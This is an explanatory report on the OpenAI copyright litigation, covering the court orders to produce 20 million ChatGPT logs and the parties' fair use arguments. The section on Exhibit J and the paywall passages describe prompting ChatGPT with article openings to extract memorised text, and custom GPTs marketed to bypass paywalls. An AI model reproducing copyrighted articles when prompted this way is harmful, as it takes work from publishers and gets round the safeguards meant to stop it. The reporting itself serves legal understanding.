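# What News Publishers Seek to Prove with ChatGPT Logs in the OpenAI Copyright Case

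## The lawsuit, the chat logs and the January 2026 order

*In re OpenAI, Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation* is a group of lawsuits in the federal court in Manhattan. News publishers and book authors accuse OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, and its partner Microsoft of copying their work without permission to build and run AI products. Both companies reply that the copying is fair use, the US defence that permits some unlicensed copying. Part of the evidence is a sample of 20 million conversations between the public and ChatGPT from December 2022 to November 2024. OpenAI wanted to hand over only the few conversations that matched the plaintiffs' works. On 5 January 2026, Judge Sidney Stein upheld orders requiring OpenAI to produce the whole sample, after removing names and other details that could identify users.

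### The parties and the court

The litigation began as separate suits. Hendrix (2026), in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*, singles out two from late 2023. The Authors Guild, an organisation for writers, sued OpenAI in September, and The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December. The Intercept, the Daily News group of papers and the Center for Investigative Reporting, a nonprofit newsroom, brought their own cases in 2024. Ziff Davis, a publisher of technology and entertainment websites, followed in 2025. The Times and these four publishers are the news plaintiffs. They say the defendants infringed the copyright in about 10.8 million articles, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026).

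In April 2025 the federal panel that groups related cases sent a dozen of them to Stein. In this arrangement, called multidistrict litigation, one judge handles the evidence-gathering and shared legal questions for suits filed in different places. By January 2026 the group had grown to 16 suits, according to the National Law Review's *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (2026). The book authors, who hope to represent a class of writers, are the "class plaintiffs" in the court papers. They have their own briefs and evidence about books, but they also obtained the chat logs.

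Stein (2025), in *Order Referring Cases to a Magistrate Judge*, referred scheduling, settlement talks and discovery to Magistrate Judge Ona Wang. Discovery is the stage before trial at which each side must give the other relevant evidence, so Wang was the first to decide what OpenAI had to produce. A party can object to Stein, but under the federal rules he may set aside her decision only if it is clearly erroneous or contrary to law. That test is hard to meet, which affects how much to read into the January ruling.

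Stein has also dismissed some of the claims, though the core accusation of copying has survived. In April 2025 he rejected most of OpenAI's request to dismiss claims, according to *Judge Stein issues opinion rejecting most of OpenAI's motion to dismiss claims* (2025), on the blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World. He did dismiss one of the Times's claims about copyright management information (details such as author, title and copyright notice), but let the Daily News and the Center for Investigative Reporting pursue theirs against OpenAI. He dismissed further claims by Ziff Davis in December 2025, and more by both Ziff Davis and the Times in August 2026.

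### What an output log contains

An output log is the stored record of a ChatGPT conversation, containing every prompt the user typed and every answer the model gave. In its December objections to Wang's orders, OpenAI (2025) said that ChatGPT users hold hundreds of millions of conversations a month and that it compresses the records before moving them to long-term storage. After that, it said, only a little information about each conversation, such as its date, remains searchable. OpenAI argued that it would first have to decompress billions of chats to find every one that mentions The New York Times. The news plaintiffs now call this account false and say OpenAI had working search tools all along.

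The sample of 20 million chat logs covers only consumer accounts. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) reports that it excludes customers of ChatGPT Enterprise, Edu and Business, as well as developers who use the models through OpenAI's programming interface, or API. The logs therefore show how the general public used ChatGPT over two years, but not how companies used the same models.

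OpenAI described de-identification as removing names, contact details and identifying numbers. Other private information, such as a user's medical history, finances or unpublished source code, can stay in the text as long as nothing there identifies the user. Much of the later argument about privacy concerned this remaining information.

### Three acts of copying

The news plaintiffs complain of three different acts, and the logs bear on each of them differently.

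The first is training. ChatGPT runs on large language models, programs that learn from enormous quantities of text to predict what words come next. To train one, a developer has to copy the text. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) lists among its sources a filtered version of Common Crawl, a nonprofit's public index of billions of web pages, some of them news articles. OpenAI also built its own datasets from other websites, and these included some news too. This copying happens before any user types a question. The direct evidence of it is in the training datasets, which the plaintiffs' experts inspected on OpenAI's laptops in a single room in San Francisco.

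Grounding happens after training, when ChatGPT answers a question. The system fetches text from the web, and the model bases its answer on that text. Engineers also call this retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, and OpenAI calls its service Browse. ChatGPT can therefore use an article published only hours earlier, even though no model has been trained on it.

An answer can itself repeat a work the model trained on, word for word or nearly so, which is usually called regurgitation. It can also repeat sentences from a page that ChatGPT fetched a moment earlier. The two look alike to a reader, but the copying behind them happened at different times and by different means.

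A chat log can show that ChatGPT fetched an article or repeated a passage from it. It is much weaker evidence about training, since a model may have trained on an article and never repeat a line of it. This limits how far the logs can settle the case, because the news plaintiffs' request for judgment without trial covers only training, as PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026) notes. OpenAI accuses the plaintiffs of confusing training with web browsing, and it has asked for judgment on both.

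The court could also rule differently on different acts. In October 2026, the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, asked the court for permission to file a brief supporting neither side. According to Rijo's summary, the foundation thinks training the models was probably fair use, but fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably was not.

### The four fair use factors

Judges decide fair use case by case. Congress listed four factors for them to weigh, and they may consider others:

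1. The purpose and character of the use: what the copier did with the work, whether for profit, and whether the use is "transformative", meaning that it has a new purpose or character.
2. The nature of the copyrighted work: copying from factual writing is easier to justify than copying from fiction.
3. The amount taken: how much of the work the copier used, and how important that part was.
4. The effect on the market: whether the use harms the sales or value of the original, for instance because people turn to the copy instead.

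### From 1.4 billion conversations to 20 million

The Times sent OpenAI its first requests for evidence in February 2024, two months after suing. In May 2024 the news plaintiffs asked specifically for chat logs "related to" their content, with each user query paired with its response. The class plaintiffs made a similar request about books in June. OpenAI answered that it could not readily search its stored logs and the parties should draw a sample instead.

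They then argued about its size for more than a year. On 20 May 2025 the news plaintiffs proposed a sample of more than 1.4 billion conversations. OpenAI offered up to 20 million in June. In July the news plaintiffs asked Wang to order a sample of 120 million, and OpenAI insisted that 20 million was "surely more than enough". The news plaintiffs accepted 20 million but kept the right to ask for more. In August they picked nearly 20 million conversations from a list that OpenAI had supplied, which contained information about the chats but not their text. OpenAI began retrieving, decompressing and de-identifying them.

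The parties had agreed on the size of the sample but not on whether OpenAI had to produce all of it. On 14 October 2025 the news plaintiffs asked OpenAI to commit to doing so. OpenAI refused but offered to help identify the relevant conversations and produce those. The next day the news plaintiffs told Wang that OpenAI had reneged on a deal. OpenAI said it had never agreed to produce the whole sample, only to create one that the parties could search.

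OpenAI set out its alternative in detail on 30 October. The parties would agree on search terms and use n-gram matching, which looks for runs of consecutive words that a conversation shares with an article. OpenAI would produce the matching logs under confidentiality protections. For everything else, the plaintiffs would get statistics from classifiers, programs that sort conversations by type, so nobody on their side would read the chats.

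The difference between the two positions was large. OpenAI pointed out that the news plaintiffs and their expert had themselves estimated that between 0.001% and 0.006% of ChatGPT conversations had a specific connection to their works. In a sample of 20 million, that is 200 to 1,200 conversations.

Volume aside, if OpenAI ran the search and handed over the results, the news plaintiffs would have had trouble checking what the search had missed. Data Privacy and Security Insider says in its account of the January ruling that the party that controls the tools and the matching rules also controls what its opponent can test. OpenAI answered that both sides would agree on the methods and had already relied on n-gram searches of the training data for months.

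### Wang's orders of November and December 2025

In a two-page *Order* dated 7 November 2025, Wang sided with the news plaintiffs. She noted that the parties "vehemently dispute" whether they had a deal, but found production of the logs appropriate either way. OpenAI, she found, had failed to explain why its users would not be adequately protected by the de-identification of every log and by the court's existing protective order, which limits what the parties may do with each other's evidence.

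Wang also drew on a case that OpenAI had cited when it argued for a smaller sample. In that California case, between music publishers and Anthropic, the maker of the chatbot Claude, a judge had used a statistical formula to set the size of a sample of user records. The same judge later ordered Anthropic to produce all five million records, and Wang wrote that OpenAI had not explained why that order was not equally instructive. She gave OpenAI until 14 November, or seven days after it finished de-identifying the logs.

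OpenAI asked Wang to reconsider. It argued that Anthropic had volunteered its whole sample, so the California judge never had to weigh users' privacy against compelled disclosure. This was a fair distinction. In a letter to Wang, the News Plaintiffs (2025) called the privacy concern a pretext for withholding evidence.

Wang refused again on 3 December, giving fuller reasons. She found that the entire sample was relevant, including logs with no trace of the plaintiffs' articles, because those could bear on OpenAI's fair use defence. She accepted that users' privacy interests were "sincere", but thought three things protected them adequately: the cut from tens of billions of logs to 20 million, the de-identification, and the protective order. She considered the burden of production minimal. She also wondered why OpenAI had spent the time and money de-identifying all 20 million logs if it never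 meant to produce them. OpenAI replied that it always de-identifies conversations before analysing their content.

The next day she directed OpenAI to give the same logs to the class plaintiffs, and on 10 December she declined to put her orders on hold while Stein considered them. OpenAI therefore produced a first version of the logs on 15 December, three weeks before he ruled. The news plaintiffs say it was so heavily redacted that they had to wait until 22 January for a fuller one.

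### Stein's ruling of 5 January 2026

OpenAI made two main arguments in its objections to Stein. The first was that Wang had mistaken anonymity for privacy, since removing a name does not make a conversation about someone's immigration status any less private. The anonymity was not certain either. OpenAI recalled that in 2006, two Times reporters identified one of the 650,000 anonymised users whose searches America Online had published. It added that Wang had let the Times withhold its own employees' chats with OpenAI's models on similar grounds.

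OpenAI relied on *SEC v. Rajaratnam*, a 2010 decision of the federal appeals court that sits above Stein's. The trial judge in that case had ordered two defendants to give the Securities and Exchange Commission thousands of wiretapped conversations. The appeals court held that the judge had gone too far by not limiting the disclosure to relevant calls, and said that a protective order did not fix the problem. OpenAI's other main argument was that Wang had ignored its less intrusive proposal.

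Stein rejected both. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* quotes his finding that Wang's rulings were "neither clearly erroneous nor contrary to law". He agreed that the three safeguards were sufficient. He distinguished *Rajaratnam* because the calls in that case were recorded secretly and perhaps illegally, whereas ChatGPT users had "voluntarily submitted their communications" to OpenAI and nobody questioned OpenAI's right to keep them.

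He found that OpenAI had cited no case requiring a judge to choose the least burdensome form of discovery. OpenAI also complained that Wang never said why she rejected its alternative, the search-term proposal. Belanger (2026), in *News orgs win fight to access 20M ChatGPT logs*, quotes the judge's answer that Wang had adequately explained why she wanted the whole sample produced and did not need to say more.

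Stein decided only that Wang could reasonably choose full production, not that it was the best way to balance the two interests, so the ruling is narrower than some of the coverage implied. In a 2021 case about the weight-loss app Noom, another magistrate judge in the same court had instead ordered the use of search terms to narrow a set of customers' chats. Wang thought that case was different because even the unrelated logs in this one were relevant to the defence.

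The point about voluntary submission also has limits, because people who typed their troubles into ChatGPT chose to share them with OpenAI, not with the Times's lawyers. In practice, their protection comes from the protective order and the conditions of access. OpenAI says in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* that these aim to stop the plaintiffs from copying or printing material that is not directly relevant to the case, and that it has complied with the ruling.

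### Where the case stands

In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million logs in addition to the 20 million, all from before it introduced a filter to block regurgitation, as Bloomberg Law reported in *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). In July the News Plaintiffs (2026) asked the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the 20 million sample at all, arguing that deletions and substitutions had skewed it.

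On 4 September 2026 OpenAI, Microsoft and the news plaintiffs all moved for summary judgment, a ruling without trial that is available when there is no genuine dispute over any fact that matters. Stein accepted 56 briefs from outside groups on 6 November, and the US Justice Department has separately backed the companies' fair use defence. In *My amicus brief in the OpenAI/Microsoft generative AI copyright litigation*, Sag expects the decision to be the first anywhere on news publishers' claims over AI training.

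The motions were still undecided in mid-November. In the parallel case over books, the Authors Guild's *Fair Use Goes to the Judge* (2026) reported on 24 November that both sides had filed their final briefs and the court had not yet scheduled a hearing.

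## What the news publishers want the logs to prove

In their July 2026 motion for sanctions, the News Plaintiffs asked the court to find that ChatGPT's logs contain "substantial and systematic" grounding on and regurgitation of their articles, or would have contained them if OpenAI had produced the logs properly. To fit that description, the copying has to amount to more than a few stray passages and come from the way ChatGPT normally works.

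The publishers argue that ChatGPT gave ordinary people the text of news articles and also based answers on articles it had fetched moments before. They say some of those articles were for subscribers only, and the people asking got the reporting without paying. They also argue that people came to use ChatGPT for news in place of the publishers' own sites, and that OpenAI knew all this. Each of these claims needs a different kind of evidence, and the logs are much better at supplying some kinds than others.

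### What a log would have to contain

The Times alleges that ChatGPT repeats its articles word for word or closely summarises them. To support the claim of word-for-word copying, a log must contain an answer with a passage that matches one of the works at issue in the case and is long and original enough for copyright to protect. If a user pasted in an article and asked ChatGPT to shorten it, the matching text came from the user, which is one reason the publishers asked for each query paired with its response.

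Summaries are harder to use as evidence. In his April 2025 *Opinion* for the US District Court for the Southern District of New York, Stein dismissed a claim by the Center for Investigative Reporting over ChatGPT's abridgements of its articles, holding that the examples in its complaint were not similar enough to the originals to infringe. Copyright does not cover facts, so a log showing an accurate summary in new wording probably does not prove that the answer itself infringed. The publishers can still argue that the answer lost them a reader.

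In grounding, ChatGPT can fetch an article and draw on it without repeating a sentence, so the answer may not show that the article was used. OpenAI describes how Browse turns a question into a search query, then extracts an excerpt from each page it reads. The user never sees these excerpts. The publishers say the infringing copies are made in these hidden steps, so they need logs that record which pages the system requested and, ideally, what text it received.

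The publishers have had trouble reading those records. According to the News Plaintiffs, OpenAI said it had no documentation explaining every field in its logs, and even the less redacted version of the sample hides some of the publishers' names and web domains. The 20 million sample is still their main evidence about grounding in real conversations, because two older collections, of 78 million and 10 million conversations, contain no browsing data. Those collections appear to be the 88 million logs that Wang ordered OpenAI to produce in March 2026.

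OpenAI says the publishers told it they might find people using ChatGPT to get around the Times's paywall. The Times has had a paywall since 2011 and reported nearly 10.1 million paid subscribers in its complaint. A convincing log would show a user naming or linking to a subscriber-only article and ChatGPT supplying most of its text. The publishers could check their own records to see whether the article was behind the paywall that day, but not whether the user already had a subscription, because de-identification removes the details needed to find out.

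PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case* reports that the publishers' September 2026 brief also lists custom versions of ChatGPT that outsiders built, with names such as "Bypass Paywall" and "Remove Paywall". The names are good evidence of what the builders were offering, but only conversations can show whether the tools worked.

A log can support the claim that ChatGPT served as a news source even if it contains no article text. For example, a user might ask about an event that the publishers covered, get a full enough answer, and stop there. The publishers allege in their complaints that ChatGPT's web-based answers quote and paraphrase at length and, unlike a search engine, don't send readers on to the publisher. But a log does not record what the user would have read without ChatGPT, so the publishers need other evidence, such as traffic data,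 to show that they lost a visit.

Losing readers to ChatGPT is also no longer a legal claim of its own. In the April 2025 opinion, Stein dismissed the publishers' claims for misappropriation of "hot news", a doctrine that can protect time-sensitive reporting from rivals who free-ride on it. Lost readers now matter mainly as harm to the market under the fourth fair use factor, where they may matter a great deal. Two California rulings found AI training to be fair use, but the Times argues that the plaintiffs in those cases failed to show that the AI's output competed with their work, according to Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up*. Logs of people getting their news from ChatGPT could help the publishers show such competition.

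The logs are weakest as evidence of what OpenAI knew. A conversation records what ChatGPT wrote, but not whether anyone at the company saw it. To show what the company knew, the publishers rely on OpenAI's internal searches for copied text. In November 2024 the Times asked for documents about OpenAI's ability to spot conversations in which its products output copyrighted material. The results of such searches would also test OpenAI's public statement in January 2024 that regurgitation was "a rare bug".

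The publishers do not need to prove every step. Their grounding claim, for example, could succeed even if ChatGPT almost never repeated an article word for word, because the copying they allege happens before the answer appears.

### Exhibit J

When the Times sued in December 2023, it already had examples of ChatGPT reproducing its articles, which it attached to the complaint as Exhibit J. IPWatchdog's *New York Judge Keeps Key Aspects of Suit Against OpenAI Alive* (2025) explains that the Times got these examples by giving ChatGPT the first few words or sentences of an article. A language model predicts what comes next, so if it has memorised the article, the opening can be enough to make it produce more of the text.

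According to IPWatchdog, OpenAI accused the Times of hacking its product with "deceptive prompts" that broke OpenAI's terms of use. The Times called the accusation "as irrelevant as it is false".

The accusation's relevance depends on what the Times wants Exhibit J to prove. The prompting method hardly matters to whether the model had memorised Times articles, because a model that continues an article accurately for several paragraphs has almost certainly seen the text before. But it matters a lot if the Times wants to prove what the public got from ChatGPT. The exhibit shows that someone who set out to extract an article could do it, but not that any reader ever had. In the publishers' favour, the prompts were not so unusual, since a reader who hits a paywall can often see the headline and opening lines and could paste them into ChatGPT, but the publishers still had to find people who had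 done so.

The exhibit probably did not come from the consumer version of ChatGPT either. According to the News Plaintiffs, OpenAI searched its API logs for the Exhibit J examples shortly after the Times sued, which suggests that the examples came through the API. The sample of 20 million logs excludes API traffic. Unlike Exhibit J, the sample could therefore show whether people with no stake in the lawsuit got similar results from the ordinary product. When Wang ordered production in November 2025, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT User Logs in Copyright Suit* (2025) similarly reported that the publishers wanted to see how people used ChatGPT to create allegedly infringing outputs.

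OpenAI was still pursuing Exhibit J in March 2026, when it asked Wang to let it question the consultant who had worked on the exhibit and to order the plaintiffs to hand over the prompts and outputs behind it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Seeks NYT's Prompts, Consultant Deposition in AI Lawsuit* (2026). A complete set would show how many attempts had failed for each one that worked, which nobody can tell from the successes alone. No ruling appears to have been reported.

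The answer matters less now because experts on both sides have since run much larger prompting experiments, but those experiments are open to the same objection. OpenAI says that even its own expert got fragments of articles only with "extreme techniques no ordinary user would conceive of". Experiments cannot show what ordinary users did, so the publishers need the users' own conversations.

### Why the publishers wanted the unrelated conversations too

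OpenAI offered to search the sample and produce the matches, which would have given the publishers most of what they first asked for in 2024. The publishers still insisted on all 20 million conversations, although almost none had a specific connection to their works.

One reason is that matches alone do not give a reliable rate. A search for shared words misses close paraphrases and answers that ChatGPT built on an article without quoting it. The only way to find out how much the search misses is to look at conversations it did not flag.

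The rate also depends on which conversations are counted. Suppose 1,000 conversations in the sample drew on the publishers' articles. That is 0.005% of all 20 million, but if all 1,000 were among 100,000 conversations about current news, the rate among those would be 1%. Most people use ChatGPT for things unrelated to journalism, so a publisher would care more about the rate among news conversations. Calculating it requires sorting the whole sample by subject.

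A low rate can also mean a large number of conversations, because OpenAI held tens of billions of them. The publishers estimated early on that between 100,000 and 600,000 of every 10 billion had a specific connection to their works. Such a connection is not necessarily infringement, and the rate can be applied to all the logs only if the sample is representative of them.

Wang ordered full production on the ground that even the unrelated logs could bear on fair use. OpenAI argues that training is transformative partly because more than a billion people use its models for a wide variety of tasks. A sample of everything people asked directly tests that claim. Even if no conversation contained text from an article, those about code and cover letters would support OpenAI's account of what the product is for, while a large share of questions about the day's news would help the publishers argue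 that it competes with them.

Full production also helped OpenAI, which used the whole sample in September 2026 to argue that regurgitation is extremely rare. By then the publishers had changed what they wanted from the logs. In July the News Plaintiffs had moved to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample, but asked to keep using conversations from it themselves to show how the products work, without presenting the sample as representative.

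The publishers have retreated from their original plan. One conversation can prove that ChatGPT copied an article, but not that the copying was "substantial and systematic". The publishers now want the court to make that finding as a penalty for OpenAI's handling of the evidence. PPC Land reports that they asked for summary judgment on grounding and outputs against Microsoft only, because they consider those issues not ready to be decided against OpenAI until the court rules on sanctions.

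### When users infringe

The publishers had a further reason to look for infringement in users' conversations. Under the doctrine of contributory infringement, a company can be liable for helping someone else infringe. The Times's original complaint included two such claims, according to *The Times's Response to OpenAI's Motion for Judgment on the Pleadings* (2026). The first was that Microsoft had helped OpenAI infringe. The second was a fallback claim that, if the users who received article text were themselves infringers, both companies had helped them.

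The fallback claim made sense because it is not obvious who makes the copy when a chatbot prints an article at a user's request. The Times mainly argued that OpenAI does, but it wanted OpenAI held liable even if a court decided that the user does. Exhibit J was poor evidence for the fallback claim because the person typing the prompts was working for the copyright owner, so the publishers needed evidence from real users.

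The claims survived a motion to dismiss in April 2025. At the time, the federal appeals court above Stein recognised three routes to contributory liability. A company could induce the infringement, supply a product tailored to it, or know about it and materially contribute. Stein assumed that the facts in the publishers' complaints were true, as the motion required, and found that the publishers had plausibly alleged the third. The publishers would eventually have to prove that users had infringed and that the companies knew or should have known, and the logs were an obvious place to look for the infringement.

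OpenAI and Microsoft wanted logs for the same dispute. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Microsoft Push for Records on Times' Use of ChatGPT Tool* (2025) reported that in August 2025 they demanded more than 80,000 records from an AI tool that the Times uses internally. They hoped to show that people use the models in ways that don't infringe copyright. The Times replied that the records were irrelevant to its contributory infringement claim.

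In December 2025 Stein let Ziff Davis's contributory claim go ahead too, on the basis that "actual or constructive knowledge" of users' infringement was enough. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Stein rejects Ziff Davis DMCA claim based on OpenAI's alleged circumvention* (2025) warned that the Supreme Court might soon reject that standard, and it did. On 25 March 2026, in *Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment*, a case about an internet provider whose customers pirated music, the court held that a service provider is liable for a user's infringement only if it intended people to use the service that way. A plaintiff can show intent in two ways:

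- The provider induced the infringement, meaning that it actively encouraged it through specific acts.
- The provider tailored the service to infringement, meaning that the service has no substantial or commercially significant lawful use.

A company is no longer liable just because it knew about infringement and carried on. The publishers would also find it hard to argue that ChatGPT has no significant lawful use, because so many people use it for other things.

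On 11 June, OpenAI asked for judgment on the claims, as Clough (2026) reported in *OpenAI Says High Court Curbed Some News Org IP Claims*. Two weeks later, The New York Times agreed to drop the claim about users. It tried to keep a contributory claim against Microsoft alone, arguing that Microsoft had induced OpenAI's infringement and given OpenAI tools tailored to infringement. That claim concerned the computing services behind the models, so users' chats would have added little to it.

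On 6 August, Stein dismissed the material contribution claims over users' infringement. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Stein denies News Plaintiffs leave to add new contributory infringement claim* (2026) quotes his order as dismissing them "with prejudice", which means the publishers cannot bring them again. He also refused to let the Times and the Daily News add their new theories against Microsoft. He dismissed Ziff Davis's active claim with prejudice too, but it can still refile over some newer models, including o1 and GPT-5, because the court had put that part of its case on hold.

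The trademark dilution claims were removed from the case in the same round. Without them, the publishers probably have less use for logs in which ChatGPT credited them with articles they never published. The Times had asked OpenAI in January 2024 to preserve such hallucinations along with everything else.

A log of a user extracting an article can still help the publishers, as evidence that OpenAI itself copied the work or that ChatGPT harmed the market for it. Proof that OpenAI knew of any infringement now matters more to whether it was wilful, and so to damages. But the dispute over who makes the copy has become riskier for the publishers, because they would lose their main way of holding OpenAI responsible if the court decided that a user who got ChatGPT to reproduce an article, not OpenAI, had copied it.

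## What OpenAI says the logs prove

OpenAI uses the same logs to argue that people do not get news articles from ChatGPT. In its September 2026 motion for summary judgment, OpenAI reported that its expert had searched the sample of 20 million logs for the works at issue in the case and found 24 instances of ChatGPT reproducing their text word for word. OpenAI reasons that a random sample this large would contain far more instances if ChatGPT competed with newspapers by giving people their articles.

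The count is unlikely to be this low by chance. If the sample is random and the search caught every match, 24 matches mean the true rate is probably between about 15 and 36 per 20 million. OpenAI also points out that the publishers' own experts, who had an incentive to find more, reported rates no higher than its own. But the low count alone does not show that ChatGPT was built to avoid copying, so OpenAI also describes how it trains its models and how people use them.

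### Regurgitation as a fault

OpenAI's account of training comes from its companion motion in the book authors' cases, which the news motion adopts. There, OpenAI (2026) explains that a model in training receives a random excerpt of text, predicts the next word, and adjusts its parameters (the numbers that determine its predictions) according to how far off it was. The model repeats this millions of times. OpenAI judges the result mainly by how well the model predicts text that was not in its training data. Memorising the training data would not help much on that test, so OpenAI offers the test as evidence that it wanted the models to learn general patterns of language.

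Models memorise text, on this account, mostly because they meet it repeatedly. A model that sees the opening of the Gettysburg Address thousands of times treats it much like a common idiom. The same can happen with a passage from a news article that many websites quote, because nothing in this stage of training tells the model which familiar passages are under copyright. OpenAI therefore accepts that regurgitation happens, but calls it an unwanted side effect. It describes four measures against it:

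- It removes repeated passages from the training data. This began by 2019 with GPT-2, and for GPT-3 OpenAI developed a way to catch near-identical copies too.
- It avoids showing the model an excerpt again until the model has been through the whole dataset, and uses standard techniques that discourage it from fixing on the quirks of a single text.
- After the main training, it teaches the model to recognise and refuse requests for copyrighted text.
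- It runs a filter that screens answers as ChatGPT writes them.

The filter covers only part of the training data. Checking every answer against trillions of words would be impractical, so OpenAI ran tests to find passages its models were prone to repeat and put those in the filter.

These measures make it more plausible that OpenAI did not want its models to repeat articles, but they don't show which of them, if any, kept the count low. The 88 million further logs, all from before the filter, allow a rough check. In the book cases, the plaintiffs searched 108 million conversations, apparently the two collections combined, and found a lower rate of copying than OpenAI's expert found in the 20 million alone. The comparison is loose because the searches used different methods, but it suggests that regurgitation of books was rare even without the filter, which on balance helps OpenAI's case.

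### Other uses, and facts in new words

OpenAI also points to the many uses of its models, from education to scientific research. It cites the Supreme Court's 2021 ruling for Google over the Android phone system, which OpenAI reads as counting the variety of things people could do with Android towards fair use. On this argument, each conversation unrelated to news supports OpenAI's claim that it copied the articles to build a general tool, not a substitute newspaper.

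Some users do ask about the news. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT gives them facts in its own words, and that nobody owns facts. Its examples include Gustavo Dudamel's appointment as music director of the New York Philharmonic and a recent high in the Dow Jones share index. A user can ask how the Giants won the pennant in 1951 and get the story as bullet points or as anecdotes from the stands. OpenAI says ChatGPT can use Browse to read fifty sources on a subject and return a summary of the main facts with links.

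If paraphrasing facts is lawful, OpenAI can say that the low count omits nothing that matters, even though a search for matching text misses paraphrases. OpenAI also argues that any answer that copied too much would need its own infringement analysis, and that the court can leave that analysis aside when it decides whether training was fair use.

OpenAI's argument is strongest against the claim that ChatGPT regularly gives readers the text of articles. It is much weaker against the grounding claim, which concerns copies that no one can count by searching ChatGPT's answers.

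### The Times's own chats

Before OpenAI had to produce its users' conversations, it sought the Times's records from ChatExplorer, an internal tool that connects Times employees to OpenAI's models through the API. The tool became generally available to employees on 13 December 2023, two weeks before the Times sued. In July 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft asked Wang to order the Times to hand over every prompt and answer, more than 80,000 records.

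The companies expected the records to show journalists using the models for research, brainstorming, editing and summarising the Times's own material. OpenAI suggested that journalists might also have used them for translation, recipes and photo captions. It argued that these uses would show that the models are transformative and undercut the claim that they harm journalism. It also wanted records of any failed attempts by Times employees to make the models regurgitate articles.

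The records also mattered to the contributory infringement claims, which were still pending at the time. A company accused of helping users infringe could defend itself by showing that its product had substantial lawful uses. Microsoft argued that the Times's records were especially good evidence of commercially significant lawful uses, because the Times is a business that benefits from the models.

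Wang (2025), in *Opinion & Order re*, refused the request on 19 September. She wrote that fair use depends on what the companies did with the Times's articles, not on what the Times did with their models. The Times could not infringe its own copyrights or be a "competing substitute" for itself. At best, the records would show that Times employees used the models for ordinary work, which nobody disputed.

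Wang added that the request would have been disproportionate even if the records had been relevant. The Times said it would have to check each record for material protected by legal or reporters' privilege. Wang calculated that this would take about 1,333 hours at a minute per record and cost more than $1 million.

The ruling was consistent with her earlier decisions. In November 2024 she had turned down a wider request about the Times's use of AI, writing that the case was not "a referendum on the benefits" of the technology. Stein let that decision stand in May 2025.

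About five months of ChatExplorer records, from November 2023 to March 2024, no longer exist. OpenAI's public account of the case says the Times "secretly deleted evidence" of how much it used the models. Wang described the loss as inadvertent. The Times had told her that an employee believed the records were under a one-year preservation policy, when the system kept them for only 90 days. She refused to let OpenAI question a Times representative about the loss because she had already found the records irrelevant.

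OpenAI objected to Stein, and the objection was still pending in December 2025. No decision appears to have been reported. The objection probably matters less now, because Stein dismissed the contributory claims over users' infringement in August 2026, so the defence based on lawful uses has little left to answer. OpenAI also has other evidence about the Times. The Times told Wang that it had produced documents on its policies, training and AI projects, and OpenAI's September motion describes what employees did with ChatExplorer, although the details are blacked out in the public version.

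Wang wrote that what mattered to the lawful-use defence was how other consumers used the models. By her account, the companies had already admitted that such evidence was "highly relevant" to the defence. OpenAI would later rely on this kind of evidence, which the sample of 20 million logs provides.

### How OpenAI changed its position

Within two months of that ruling, OpenAI was arguing that almost all of the sample was irrelevant. It relied mainly on the publishers' own early estimate of how few conversations had a specific connection to their works. In a November objection filed with Stein, OpenAI (2025) said the publishers had conceded with that estimate that more than 99.99% of the sample did not relate to their claims about ChatGPT's answers.

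The publishers had tried to replace that estimate with a much larger one, citing a paper that put between 14% and 24% of ChatGPT conversations in a category called "Seeking Information". OpenAI (2025) replied in a letter to Wang that asking how to poach an egg is also seeking information and has nothing to do with the Times. This was a good answer to the larger figure, although the category can also include searches for news, which it does not count separately.

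In the letter, OpenAI also complained of a double standard. The Times had called 82,150 of its own records too many to produce, yet it wanted 20 million conversations from people with no part in the lawsuit. OpenAI said that no court would make Google hand over millions of irrelevant Gmail messages, even under a protective order.

OpenAI went further in public, telling users in *Fighting the New York Times’ invasion of user privacy* (2025) that the demand put their privacy at risk "without actually helping resolve the lawsuit". A Times spokesperson said the post "purposely misleads its users and omits the facts", according to Fox News' *OpenAI accuses NY Times of wanting to invade millions of users' privacy*. In its December brief to Stein, OpenAI called the unrelated conversations "at best only generally relevant". Nine months later, the scarcity of matches among the 20 million conversations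 was a main argument in its request for judgment without trial.

The publishers do not seem to have commented on the September change itself, so their view of this history has to be inferred from earlier filings. They had called the privacy concern a pretext for withholding evidence, and two months before OpenAI filed its motion, they asked the court to bar it from relying on a sample they said it had skewed. Taken together, the publishers' filings accuse OpenAI of withholding the logs for as long as it could and then producing a version that favoured its own case.

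OpenAI does not appear to have explained the change directly, but two footnotes in its December brief come close. In one, OpenAI acknowledged that its defences rely "at least in part" on people mostly using ChatGPT for things unrelated to the plaintiffs' works, and argued that classifiers could show this well enough. In the other, it said the parties had agreed to use a sample to draw statistically significant conclusions about all the stored conversations.

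OpenAI's legal positions are therefore fairly easy to reconcile. In court, it mainly objected to giving its opponents the contents of unrelated chats, not to counting matches in the sample. Its October 2025 proposal already included a search for text shared with the publishers' articles, and OpenAI could presumably have reported a low count from that search without producing the other conversations. Once it had lost the privacy argument, it had little reason not to use evidence that helped its case.

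The public claim that the logs would not help resolve the lawsuit has held up much less well. Full production also let the publishers' experts search the conversations themselves, so OpenAI can now cite the low rates they found alongside its own. OpenAI's own proposal would not have given it that support, and the publishers would have found it much easier to attack a count that only OpenAI had been able to check.

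### Microsoft's separate case

Microsoft's position on training is close to OpenAI's. MLex's *Microsoft moves for judgment against news publishers' US copyright claims* (2026) quotes Microsoft's argument that training a model on the breadth of human language is "far beyond any previously existing use or market". In the book cases, Microsoft called training an "exceedingly transformative" way to use written works, according to MLex's *Microsoft moves for judgment against authors’ US copyright claims* (2026).

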